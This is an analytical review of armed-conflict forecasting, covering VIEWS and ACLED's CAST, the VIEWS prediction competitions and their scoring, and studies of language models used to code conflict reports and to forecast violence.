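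Wider coverage might not have helped much. Past deaths are the strongest predictor in VIEWS, and in early 2022 they would have led it to forecast more of the low-level fighting that eastern Ukraine had seen since 2014. The clearest sign of an invasion was the Russian army gathering at the border. None of the data in the 2020 ensemble measured troop movements, although Crisis Group's monthly warnings might have reflected them.

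VIEWS covered Sudan, and its forecasts from early 2020 showed the risk there increasing through 2022. This was correct as a long-term warning, but the data gave little sign of the war that began on 15 April 2023. ACLED's *Sudan Situation Update* (2023), published on 14 April, reported 48 violent events and just over 60 deaths in the previous four weeks. Communal militias in Darfur were involved in more than half of the violence. The update's main subject was the plan for a civilian government.

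The army and the RSF began fighting in Khartoum the next day. ACLED's *Regional Overview* (2023) put political violence in the first week at more than four times the weekly average for the past year. VIEWS had even less data to work with than ACLED's figures suggest, because its definition of state-based conflict excludes fighting between communal militias. The army and the RSF had also been on the same side until then, so a model had no history of deaths between them to extrapolate from.

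The timing of the data made Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 harder to forecast. The newest VIEWS forecast at the time probably used data up to the end of August, so October was its second month and nothing that happened in September could affect it. The team had trained the models on data from 1990 to 2017 and set their weights using data from 2018 to 2021. The attackers had also kept their plans secret, as coup plotters do.

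PRIO's claim for 2023 implies that VIEWS missed four of the ten deadliest countries that year. PRIO does not name the four, but Sudan and Palestine/Israel are likely among them, since both wars began well after the start of the year. The claim also omits the probabilities that VIEWS gave these two countries, which would be a much better test than whether they appeared on a list.

Two months after the Hamas attack, Hegre acknowledged this weakness in a talk: "We underpredict onset cases". He also showed how much outcomes vary around a low forecast. When VIEWS predicted between 3 and 10 deaths in a country over the next twelve months, the median outcome was one death, but at least 30 people died in 5 per cent of cases. A reader who sees only "five deaths" can't tell that this risk exists or how bad the worst cases might be.

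### Blurred maps

Averaging has a similar effect on maps. *The geometry of conflict* examines the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 map cells, but only seven cells exceeded that threshold. At most seven of the 19 forecasts could have been right, so precision was 37 per cent at best.

The forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It gave high figures to the four cells that had been most violent and medium figures to the cells around them. Models produce this pattern because they learn that violence in one cell raises the risk in neighboring cells, and they usually apply the same relationship everywhere, but fighting may follow a road or stay within one town.

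A map that spreads predicted deaths over many cells can be the best available forecast when nobody knows where the next attack will happen. Suppose an attack will kill 190 people in one of 19 cells, and each cell is equally likely. The forecast average is 10 deaths per cell, so the map shows more than seven deaths in all 19 cells, although only one will have any. The total is right, and an aid worker can stay safe by avoiding the whole area, but the map can't help anyone choose between two neighbouring districts within it.

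*The geometry of conflict* proposes another method, ShapeFinder, which searches the historical data for sequences of violence with a similar shape, even if they differ in size and speed, and uses what followed them as its forecast. On the Kenya–Somalia border, it predicted that eight cells would have more than seven deaths, and seven did. This is a single example from a paper that introduces a rival to VIEWS, but the paper also reports better accuracy than VIEWS across Africa and the Middle East.

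### ACLED's alert system

ACLED's own forecasting system, the Conflict Alert System (CAST), predicts the number of violent events up to six months ahead for countries and their largest subdivisions worldwide. Because CAST counts events, a massacre of 500 people may count the same as a shooting that kills nobody. VIEWS counts deaths, so the two systems' scores can't be compared directly.

ACLED publishes a check on the accuracy of its CAST forecasts every month. CAST forecast 14,583 events for May 2025, and ACLED (2025) reports that 1,184 more occurred, a difference of 8 per cent. A worldwide total can make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because errors in different countries partly cancel out. If a system forecasts 100 events too many in Iraq and 100 too few in India, the two errors don't affect its total.

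The total also changes fairly slowly. In its January report, ACLED published CAST's forecasts of 16,227 events for December 2024 and 13,971 for January 2025. The average of those two numbers, used as a forecast for May, would have been only 4 per cent too low, closer than CAST's own forecast. One month is too little to judge the system by, but it shows that a small error in the total is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

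The results for individual countries are more informative. CAST's forecasts were within 5 per cent of the actual count for five of the countries and territories with at least 20 violent events in May, a group that probably numbers several dozen. The largest errors included forecasts that were too low for India, Palestine and Ukraine, and too high for Iraq. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes that month for the first time in years, and VIEWS also struggles to forecast sudden changes like this.

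CAST can also overreact to recent events. After violence in Syria rose steeply one March and April, the actual number of events in May, 546, was about 15 per cent below CAST's forecast. ACLED concluded that the system had been too sensitive to the increase. CAST was much more accurate about the kinds of violence, forecasting that explosions and other remote attacks would make up 48 per cent of events, when the actual share was 50 per cent. For June, it lowered its forecast only slightly, to 631 events, still well above May's actual total.

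## The VIEWS prediction competitions: complex models against recent history

The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to forecast the same conflicts, and has compared their forecasts with those produced by very simple rules. Both competitions included a test on a period that was still in the future when the forecasts were submitted. The competitions offer the best evidence so far on whether elaborate models forecast violence better than simple rules based on a country's recent history.

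### Forecasting changes in violence, 2020–2021

By 2020, models could forecast fairly well that a war would continue, but they still predicted sudden rises and falls in violence poorly. In the first competition, teams therefore had to forecast how deaths from state-based conflict in Africa would change between August 2020, the last month with data, and each month from October 2020 to March 2021 (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*). They could forecast for countries, map cells or both. Fifteen teams entered by the 30 September deadline.

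The organisers measured change as the difference in ln(deaths + 1), so a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as one from 1,000 to 2,700. The main score was the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast and actual change. An outside committee of three, including Nils Weidmann, chose the winners. It criticised the scale because a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts about as much as one from 10 to 100, even though the first may be the start of a war.

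As benchmarks, the organisers provided a random forest, which used more than 400 predictors for its country forecasts, and a rule that forecast no change anywhere. The random forest was easier to beat, and all the country-level entries did better than it in October.

Whether the entries beat the no-change rule depends on the measure. The committee concluded that some entries beat it on squared error, for both countries and cells. But the rule beat every country-level entry on a measure the organisers had designed, which adds a penalty to the absolute error when a model gets the direction of change wrong. It did so partly because the measure was flawed. The original version counted a forecast of zero as both a rise and a fall, so the no-change rule could never get the direction wrong. The committee set the measure aside and based its accuracy awards on squared error alone. In *The 2023/24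 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, their account of the second competition, the organisers conceded that the no-change rule had beaten most of the models on common measures.

| Level | Winner | Error | Runner-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Ettensperger | 0.656 | Mueller and Rauh | 0.732 |
| Map cells | D'Orazio and Lin | 0.025 | Radford | 0.031 |

The cell scores are much lower because almost all cells had no deaths before or after. Ettensperger's entry combined several models. Mueller and Rauh, the founders of ConflictForecast, used their news topics and came second, which is evidence that the topics help forecast events that have not yet happened. D'Orazio and Lin relied on the record of violence. They came first for cells but did poorly for countries, and they suggested that other kinds of data matter more at the country level.

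Radford's entry tended to forecast a fall wherever there had been deaths in the last month of data. This is a sensible forecast, because a cell with 20 deaths in one month often has none two months later. It also means that a model can beat the no-change rule on squared error without foreseeing any new violence. (The organisers did find that the models generally handled rises better than falls.)

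### Tigray and Tanzania

The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region began in November 2020, the second month of the forecast period. The models' conflict data ended in August, so it did not cover the final weeks before the war, including the regional election that Tigray held on 9 September, which the federal government considered illegal.

As a group, the models failed this test. Their country-level forecasts were noticeably worse for February 2021, when violence escalated sharply in Ethiopia's Tigray region, killing more than 1,300 people in a single month. Deaths also rose in Mali that February and fell steeply in Mozambique, and these three countries had the largest effect on the scores.

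One war can raise a month's average error considerably. Suppose a country had 20 deaths in August and 1,300 in February. A forecast of no change would be wrong by 4.1 on the logarithmic scale, or 17 when squared. Averaged over some 54 African countries, that miss would add roughly 0.3 to the month's error, almost half of Ettensperger's average score.

Nearly all the models forecast too much violence in Ethiopia for October, the month before the war. The models were forecasting the change since August, so one that expected no change would also have been too high if deaths had fallen. The overestimates are therefore not clear evidence of an early warning.

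Tanzania was a smaller but clearer example of an onset. In October 2020, Islamic State fighters from Mozambique extended their insurgency into Tanzania, and most of the models failed to predict it.

The forecasts were scored on only six months, so luck probably affected the results. The models did better for March 2021 than for October 2020, although forecasting should get harder further ahead. The organisers attributed this to random fluctuation. They had also asked for forecasts for 2017 to 2019, and the entries ranked in much the same order for those years, which makes the ranking more credible.

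### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

The second competition asked for probabilities instead of single numbers, since an average can hide a small risk of a very large death toll.

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The forecasts covered countries worldwide or map cells in Africa and the Middle East. For each place and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death counts. If 900 out of 1,000 were zero, the forecast gave a 90 per cent chance of no deaths. PRIO put all the forecasts on a public dashboard in July 2024, so nobody could adjust them later.

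The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, and y is the actual number. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if the actual number was at most x, and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the squared differences between F(x) and this term over every possible number of deaths x.

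A forecast of four equally likely death tolls, 0, 0, 0 and 100, gives a 75 per cent chance that the toll will be at or below any whole number from 0 to 99. If nobody dies, the correct probability is 1, so the gap is 0.25 at each of those 100 numbers and the score is 0.25² × 100 = 6.25. If 100 people die, the correct probability is 0, so the gap is 0.75 and the score is 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

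The last two columns of the table show the average score when the true chance of 100 deaths is 25 per cent or 1 per cent.

| Forecast | Nobody dies | 100 people die | Average, 25% chance | Average, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of 100 deaths | 6.25 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 6.75 |
| 1% chance of 100 deaths | 0.01 | 98.01 | 24.51 | 0.99 |
| No deaths | 0 | 100 | 25 | 1 |

In each case, forecasting the true chance gives the best average score, so a team gains nothing by exaggerating or understating a risk. But forecasting a small risk correctly barely improves the score. When the true chance is 1 per cent, the improvement over a forecast of no deaths is only 1 per cent. A model can improve its score by a large amount only by identifying the few places where violence is likely.

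The CRPS also uses raw death counts rather than their logarithms, so the largest wars dominate it. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, almost the same twelve months that the competition covered. A 10 per cent error there would affect the score more than missing a new conflict that killed 5,000 people.

### Conflictology

The organisers' strongest baseline, Conflictology, takes a country's death counts for the last twelve months with data and treats them as equally likely outcomes for each month of the coming year. If a country had nine months without deaths and three with 5, 20 and 40 deaths, the forecast is a 75 per cent chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other figures. For map cells, one version also uses the counts from the eight surrounding cells, which gives 108 values. Weather forecasters have long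 used similar baselines.

Conflictology has no other predictors and nothing to fit. The organisers added it on the scoring committee's advice after the competition had begun, so they use it for information rather than as an official benchmark. They credit the first use of the idea to two contestants, Drauz and Becker, whose version chooses how many past months to use for each country.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* gives the baselines' scores for country forecasts of 2018 to 2023.

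| Baseline | CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2022 | CRPS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflictology | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| Last known month repeated, with slight variation | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |

Simple persistence did badly in the last row because its forecasts for 2023 repeated the deaths of October 2022, just before a peace agreement ended the war in Tigray. The equivalent scores for map cells imply that nearly all of the error came from one cell, very probably in Tigray, with about 120,000 recorded deaths that month. Repeating that figure adds an error of 120,000 for every month of peace. Conflictology is much less sensitive to one extreme month because it treats that month's figure as only one of twelve equally likely values. If the other eleven are zero, the CRPS for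 a month of peace is (1/12)² × 120,000, or about 830.

Conflictology did slightly worse in 2022 than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. It can't forecast more deaths than a country had in its worst month of the past year, and it gives no chance of deaths to a country that had none in that year. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had no precedent in the previous year's counts.

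### The live ranking

In February 2025, a little over halfway through the forecast year, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a method simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet, ranked ahead of all 24 entries for both countries and map cells.

The closest challengers in forecasting countries were also fairly simple. Randahl and Vegelius used a Markov model, which sorts countries into a few states, such as peace or war, and estimates the chance of moving from one to another. Patrick Brandt used a regression based mainly on past deaths. Two teams entered transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but PRIO did not name either among the challengers.

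The year suited a method based on recent history because the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan all continued. Each had been under way for at least six months when the data ended in April 2024. Conflictology might have done much worse in a year like 2022.

The organisers planned to publish an article in autumn 2025 with the full results and the verdict of a scoring committee that included Philip Schrodt, but it does not seem to have appeared. The committee was to give roughly equal weight to the forecasts for the live year and those for 2018 to 2023.

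The one known final result comes from Mittermaier and colleagues, who reported in March 2026 that their tree-based models had finished first among all contributions for map cells. The models had already been the closest challengers to Conflictology for cells in February 2025, and they may still have finished behind it, because Conflictology is a baseline and not a contribution.

### Do tree-based models beat recent history?

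Mittermaier and colleagues also report that their models consistently beat the baselines, including Conflictology. That comparison covers map cells in the six test years from 2018 to 2023, so it does not contradict the live ranking of February 2025. The baselines are the same, and their CRPS figures match the organisers'.

| Year | Tree-based model | Conflictology with neighbouring cells | No deaths anywhere |
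|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.137 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| Average | 0.436 | 0.448 | 0.449 |

The tree-based model wins every year, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good, but its average score is only 2.6 per cent better than Conflictology's. The outcomes for these years were already known when the teams submitted their final models in June 2024. Mittermaier and colleagues tuned their settings on data up to October 2017, which limits the risk of leakage, but a test on events that have not yet happened is still stronger evidence.

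They argue that such small margins can hide real gains, because nearly all cell-months have no deaths and almost any method gets those right. Even in the test years, only about 1 per cent of cell-months had any. To find out what a small margin is worth, they simulated forecasts:

1. They generated artificial outcomes with the same share of violent cell-months as the real data.
2. They created nearly perfect forecasts for these outcomes.
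3. They replaced some of the forecasts for violent cell-months with forecasts of no deaths, and moved the displaced forecasts to peaceful ones.
4. They measured how much the score worsened.

Each 10-percentage-point loss of accuracy raised the CRPS by 0.018 in the simulation of 2018 and by 0.027 in the simulation of 2023. The real models beat each year's best baseline by an average of 0.007. By this measure, the gain is comparable to correctly placing three or four more of every 100 violent cell-months. If the forecast death counts are also very inaccurate, the same margin could correspond to about twice as many. The improvement is real, but their word for it, "sizable", seems generous.

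Mittermaier and colleagues also rank the methods country by country. Across all countries, the tree-based model came fifth of six on the CRPS. It always assigns at least a small probability to violence, so it scores slightly worse than the baselines in countries that stay peaceful. In countries that had violence during the year, it came first. They reasonably consider these cases the most important, but nobody knows in advance which countries will have violence. Leaving out the peaceful ones favours any method that forecasts more violence, because it removes the places where that method would raise false alarms.

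One of their results clearly understates Conflictology's performance. On a secondary measure, the log score, where lower is better, they give the version that uses only a cell's own history about 0.86, while the organisers give it 0.08 to 0.10. The gap probably arises because this score sorts the forecast values into 11 ranges and adds one artificial value to each, so that no outcome has a probability of zero. As a result, a correct forecast of no deaths scores 0.01 with 1,000 values but 0.82 with Conflictology's twelve. The tree-based model scores 0.07 to 0.09, only slightly better than the organisers' figures for Conflictology.

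### What the extra complexity adds

After the first competition, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote in *The Results of a Prediction Competition…* that complex models were "perhaps the best individual tools" for predicting conflict deaths. The February 2025 ranking is evidence against this. The results may differ partly because the first competition used a weaker simple baseline, the no-change rule, which predicts that an unusually bloody month will repeat itself. A year of past counts shows that such months usually pass, so Conflictology, which uses those counts, would probably have been harder to beat in 2020 too.

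A model can be complex because it uses many kinds of data or because it uses an elaborate algorithm, and the evidence for these differs. For map cells, extra data seem to add little. Von der Maase trained a neural network, HydraNet, only on the place and time of past violence. It had higher average precision, a summary of precision and recall across all thresholds, than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used data on protest, geography and other subjects. An elaborate algorithm can therefore extract somewhat more information from the record of violence than a simple rule does. For countries, Mueller and Rauh's second place suggests that other data can help.

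In the first competition, an average of all the entries, weighted by their accuracy on earlier years, did better than the typical entry but not as well as the best ones. When only one model is right, the others can outweigh it in the average, as in VIEWS itself.

Forecasts based on past violence also have limited practical use, however well they score. The first competition's committee, which included a former official of the German foreign ministry, noted that diplomats and aid agencies can do little about a country's past deaths or wars in neighboring countries. Such forecasts might help with planning operations, but not with deciding what to change.

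Complex models should have their clearest advantage in places with no recent violence, where Conflictology assigns zero risk. The tree-based model gives every place some chance of violence, but that chance is often too low to serve as a warning. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the monthly chance of any deaths in 2018 at under 1 per cent, but a significant number of people died there that year.

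## Language models as coders of conflict reports

Every forecast in the VIEWS competitions depended on death counts that people compiled by reading reports, which is slow and expensive. ACLED has about 250 staff, and its head, Clionadh Raleigh, told the podcast Trumanitarian that it releases 6,000 to 7,000 events a week. *Assessing Challenges* (2025), a Canadian briefing note, lists cost and timeliness among the problems with ACLED's approach. Language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by predicting words, can read reports far faster than people can.

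### From dictionaries to codebooks

A dictionary program gives a phrase the same code wherever it appears. A language model uses the surrounding words, so it can learn to interpret "fired" differently in "the president fired the general" and "soldiers fired on the crowd".

ConfliBERT, which Yibo Hu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts Google's language model BERT to texts about conflict. Its developers first trained it to guess hidden words in 33.7 gigabytes of news reports, United Nations documents and similar material. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on texts that people have already coded. According to *ConfliBERT* (2024), the model can pick out reports of political violence, sort attacks by type, and find the names of the people and organisations involved.

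In one test, the developers fine-tuned ConfliBERT on descriptions of terrorist attacks up to 2016 and applied it to 37,709 descriptions from 2017 to 2020. It chose exactly the same attack types as the human coders for 79 per cent of them. General models without this training did worse and recorded too few bombings. ConfliBERT also sorted a set of BBC articles in under four seconds, while two general models took about ten and twelve minutes.

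A general model needs no coded examples. The user gives it the report, a list of categories and, ideally, the codebook that human coders follow. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the codebook helps, using PLOVER, a coding scheme based on CAMEO in which small differences in an event can change its code. For an activist's hunger strike against the security forces, the correct code is "threaten" when the activist announces it, "protest" when the activist carries it out, and "yield" when the activist ends it after negotiations.

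The table gives F1 scores averaged over PLOVER's 15 main categories, based on 1,033 examples coded by people.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Dictionary program | 0.46 |
| General models with category names only | 0.46 |
| General models with short definitions | 0.57 |
| General models with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases | 0.63 |
| Specialised system | 0.82 |

The scores for general models are averages across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Without a codebook, these models did no better than the dictionary program. The specialised system also uses a language model, but its developers rewrote the codebook as statements for the model to check against each report and built a decision tree to choose between those statements.

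He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording. This changed 21 per cent of the answers, but accuracy barely moved, from 61.9 to 62.5 per cent, as the models made about as many errors as before on different reports. A project that reorganised its codebook in June could therefore record a change in that month's events that had nothing to do with the conflict.

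Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, also used a general model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to extract violent events from 235,000 scanned Colombian newspaper articles from 1992 to 2022. After removing repeated reports, they had 78,685 events. In their evaluations, the model was about as accurate as people reading the same scans, which were often hard to make out. It was more accurate at determining whether the guerrilla group FARC had taken part than at identifying the attacker.

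### Six models on Nigeria and Cameroon

Average accuracy can hide errors that affect one side of a conflict more than the other. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, looked for such errors in how six models classified 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, all from 2020 to 2024. Half of each country's events involved state forces and half other groups. The models classified each event from ACLED's short description as one of ACLED's six types: battles, violence against civilians, explosions and remote violence, protests, riots, and strategic developments (such as arrests or looting).

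Four of the six models were general models. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, were versions of ConfliBERT and Llama that the researchers had fine-tuned on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians, Cameroon | Same error, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 65% | 18.3% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 76% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
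| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 79% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 79% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94% | 97% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96% | 97% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Muki and Owolabi define "false illegitimation" as labelling a battle as violence against civilians, and "false legitimation" as the reverse. Subtracting the second error rate from the first shows which error a model is more prone to. Gemma mislabelled 62 of the 339 battles in Cameroon but none of the 362 attacks on civilians, a difference of 18.3 percentage points. The difference was close to zero for both fine-tuned models.

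Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With five examples, Llama's two error rates in Cameroon became almost equal, but OLMo's rate of false illegitimation rose from 4 to 11 per cent.

Some of these errors are open to dispute. In December 2023, gunmen in Oron, Nigeria, killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. ACLED coded this as a battle, while five of the six models labelled it violence against civilians. The prompt listed only the names of the six event types, so the general models were not given ACLED's rules for such cases.

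### Do the models favour the state?

Muki and Owolabi used three measures to compare how the models treated state forces and other groups. The table gives the results for Nigeria in percentage points. A negative number means the rate was lower for state forces, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in error rates.

| Model | Events labelled as attacks on civilians | Real attacks on civilians correctly labelled | Other events wrongly labelled as attacks |
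|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −12.5* | −7.3* |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5* | −5.3* |
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6* | −0.8 |

The first measure, statistical parity difference, does not account for what actually happened. If the army attacked civilians in 20 per cent of its events and rebels did so in 50 per cent of theirs, even a perfect coder would have a gap of 30 points. Muki and Owolabi nevertheless treat the gaps as evidence of bias and write that the fine-tuned models favoured the state "in identical tactical contexts".

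Model errors explain little of the 30.7-point gap between the two groups of 500 Nigerian events. AfroConfliBERT made 28 errors on the 1,000 events, which would account for only 5.6 points even if all of them had widened the gap. At least 25 points must therefore come from real differences in ACLED's data.

The other two measures are fairer because they compare the models' answers with ACLED's. Mistral correctly labelled attacks on civilians much less often when state forces carried them out than when other groups did, which is a serious fault in a system meant to document abuses. The fine-tuned models had smaller gaps, and not all of them favoured the state. AfroConfliLLAMA missed somewhat more state attacks in Nigeria, but in Cameroon AfroConfliBERT's rate of wrongly labelling events as attacks on civilians was 8.4 points higher when state forces were involved.

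### Loaded words

The researchers also inserted words into the descriptions to see whether the labels would change. As a control, they made neutral edits, such as replacing Monday with Tuesday. These neutral edits changed 12.2 per cent of labels in Cameroon and 4.4 per cent in Nigeria.

The largest effect came from adding "violating human rights" in Cameroon, which changed 66.7 per cent of labels, but this was only four of six trials pooled across all the models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 96 per cent. The evidence is stronger for Nigeria, where "unprovoked" changed 21 per cent of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19 per cent, in 114 trials each. In Cameroon, those two phrases had no clear effect beyond that of the neutral edits.

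When the researchers added condemning phrases to the Nigerian reports, OLMo and Mistral changed the most labels, at 34 and 26 per cent, compared with 8 and 11 per cent for the fine-tuned models. Not every change is a mistake, since a careful human coder might also reconsider an event after reading that soldiers had violated human rights. But a government or rebel group that supplies the press with statements could influence how events are coded through its wording.

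Asking a model to explain its labels is a poor safeguard. When inserted words changed a general-purpose model's label for a report on Cameroon, its explanation mentioned them in only 8 to 18 per cent of cases.

### How far these results carry over

None of the general models that Muki and Owolabi tested had more than 7 billion parameters. He et al. caution that larger frontier models may behave differently from the small ones in their study. GPT-4o mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024. These studies therefore can't show how well the frontier models of 2026 code conflict reports. Those models are far more capable and would probably follow a codebook better, but only a test could show whether they treat armies and rebels alike.

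The models would probably do worse on raw news, because ACLED's staff had already found the relevant reports, merged the duplicates, identified the actors and described each event in a sentence or two. The fine-tuned models had also trained on thousands of descriptions in the same style. In 8 of the 20 events that the researchers examined closely, a punctuation mark influenced AfroConfliBERT's answer more than any other part of the text.

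Other tests have the same weakness. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether models could follow a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. They used the human coders' summaries because, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the original newspaper articles were unavailable. The dataset also has only one human label per event, so when a model disagrees with that label, nobody can tell whether a second person would have disagreed too.

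Simon, Olsen and colleagues (2025) matched UCDP's events with source documents from web archives in *Abstractive Event Analysis of Armed Conflicts*. They point out that coders must often infer information that the text does not state.

### How a coding error becomes a false trend

Suppose armed men attack civilians 100 times a month in a province. Rebels carry out most of the attacks in January, but the army then takes over the area and carries out most of them by May. A language model correctly labels 90 per cent of the rebels' attacks and 70 per cent of the army's, and labels the rest as battles. This gap is slightly smaller than the one Mistral had in Nigeria.

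| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by rebels | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Attacks by the army | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| **All attacks on civilians** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Recorded attacks by rebels | 72 | 45 | 18 |
| Recorded attacks by the army | 14 | 35 | 56 |
| **All recorded attacks on civilians** | **86** | **80** | **74** |
| Attacks recorded as battles | 14 | 20 | 26 |

Civilians are in as much danger as before, but recorded attacks on them fall by 14 per cent. A forecasting model that extends the trend would predict 68 attacks in July. If July were like May, the record would contain 74 attacks, and the forecast would seem only slightly too low, even though the real number was 100. The same error would raise forecasts of battles, because the number of attacks wrongly recorded as battles nearly doubles.

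If the model had instead missed 20 per cent of attacks by both sides, it would have recorded 80 attacks every month and created no trend. An error rate that is the same for all actors harms forecasts less than one that differs between them, even if overall accuracy is similar.

People can correct the record by coding a random sample of each side's events themselves and measuring the share of attacks the model finds. Dividing May's 18 by 0.9 and its 56 by 0.7 gives the true figures of 20 and 80. They would need to repeat the check regularly, because a new model, a reworded prompt or a change in the news could alter the error rates.

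### How ACLED and UCDP use AI

Both organisations still present their data as the work of people. Högbladh describes UCDP's event data as "manually curated and compiled", with software helping to retrieve, filter, store and check the material. More than 50 automatic tests check for problems such as wrong coordinates, but only a human coder can change an entry.

ACLED calls its dataset "researcher-led and researcher-coded". According to its account of quality control, a regional manager and then a global team review the events for consistency after the first coding. ACLED automates some details. For the war in Ukraine, it uses automatically generated tags to track attacks that damage homes, schools, hospitals and energy supplies.

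Many automated coders are also trained on human-coded records. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses UCDP's events to label the news articles they were coded from and trains a model on those articles. The model can then be applied to reports from months nobody has coded. If human coding stopped, developers would have no new examples for updating such models or detecting their errors. ACLED's terms forbid using its data to train AI systems in a way that creates a substitute for ACLED.

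### What a better coder cannot recover

Language models could add many reported events that nobody had time to code, especially from local newspapers in languages that few coders read. The Colombian project is a good example, but its dataset contains relatively few cases of harassment and other less violent crimes, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to the press being less likely to report them. The newspaper dataset and the database of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory each include events that the other lacks.

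Some reports lack the detail a forecaster needs. Högbladh gives the example of a government statement that 29 people had died over six days in several clashes. No coder, human or machine, can work out from that statement how many clashes there were, or where and on which day each person died. Nor can a language model code an attack that no one reported.

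## Language models as conflict forecasters

Besides coding reports, a language model can make the forecast itself. A user can ask for the chance that violence in Somalia will rise next month and get a number with reasons attached, without compiling any data or fitting a statistical model. Researchers have tested this in three ways:

- **From memory.** The model gets only the question, such as a country and a month. It relies on its training text, which ends at a date called the training cutoff.
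- **With supplied evidence.** The researcher adds recent event counts, death tolls or news articles.
- **As an agent.** The model runs its own searches, reads what it finds and does calculations before it answers.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, compared 12 recent models with and without research tools on 230 prediction-market events from March to June 2026. The tools improved the Brier score of all 12. With tools, forecasts also got better as the outcome drew nearer, while forecasts from memory stayed flat. Even so, the best model scored 0.546, against 0.498 for the market's own prices. (Most questions had several possible answers, which raises the scores.)

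Most published tests on armed conflict use the first two methods and older models. The best results on general forecasting questions come from agents, so the two sets of results are hard to combine.

### A test on 22 countries

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) examined whether models forecast worse for wars that the English-language press neglects. For each of 22 countries, Nemkova divided the number of English-language conflict articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event, South Sudan 1.0, Ukraine 4.2, Iran 12 and Israel 64. Israel's ratio was 224 times Myanmar's.

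The task was to predict whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed a recent baseline by more than 30 per cent. The test covered the last 30 months for each country, which gave 660 cases, 132 of them escalations. Nemkova first gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o only the country's name and the dates, then added three months of event counts in a second round. She compared both models with a logistic regression that used eleven figures from the latest 30 days but not the country's identity.

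The precision and recall figures in the paper imply the following totals.

| Method | Warnings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 660 | 20% | 100% | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 30% | 59% | 0.402 |
| Llama, country name only | 456 | 24% | 83% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 273 | 25% | 52% | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 201 | 21% | 32% | 0.252 |
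| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 | 16% | 18% | 0.168 |

Given only the country's name, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four most heavily covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) and missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that language models "do not forecast conflict — they categorize it", and attributes this to uneven coverage in their training text.

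### What the test can support

The models sorted countries into types, but the paper's country results suggest that differences in news coverage were not the reason. Llama's predictions depended much more on whether a country was known for violence than on how many articles each incident received. It predicted escalation in all 30 months for Israel, the most heavily covered of the 22 countries, and for Ukraine, Palestine, Sudan, Haiti and Mali, but never for Belarus or Poland.

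Articles per event is also a poor measure of how much text about a country a model was trained on. Ukraine had the most articles of any country in the data, 1.1 million, but it falls in the middle group by Nemkova's ratio because it also had the most events.

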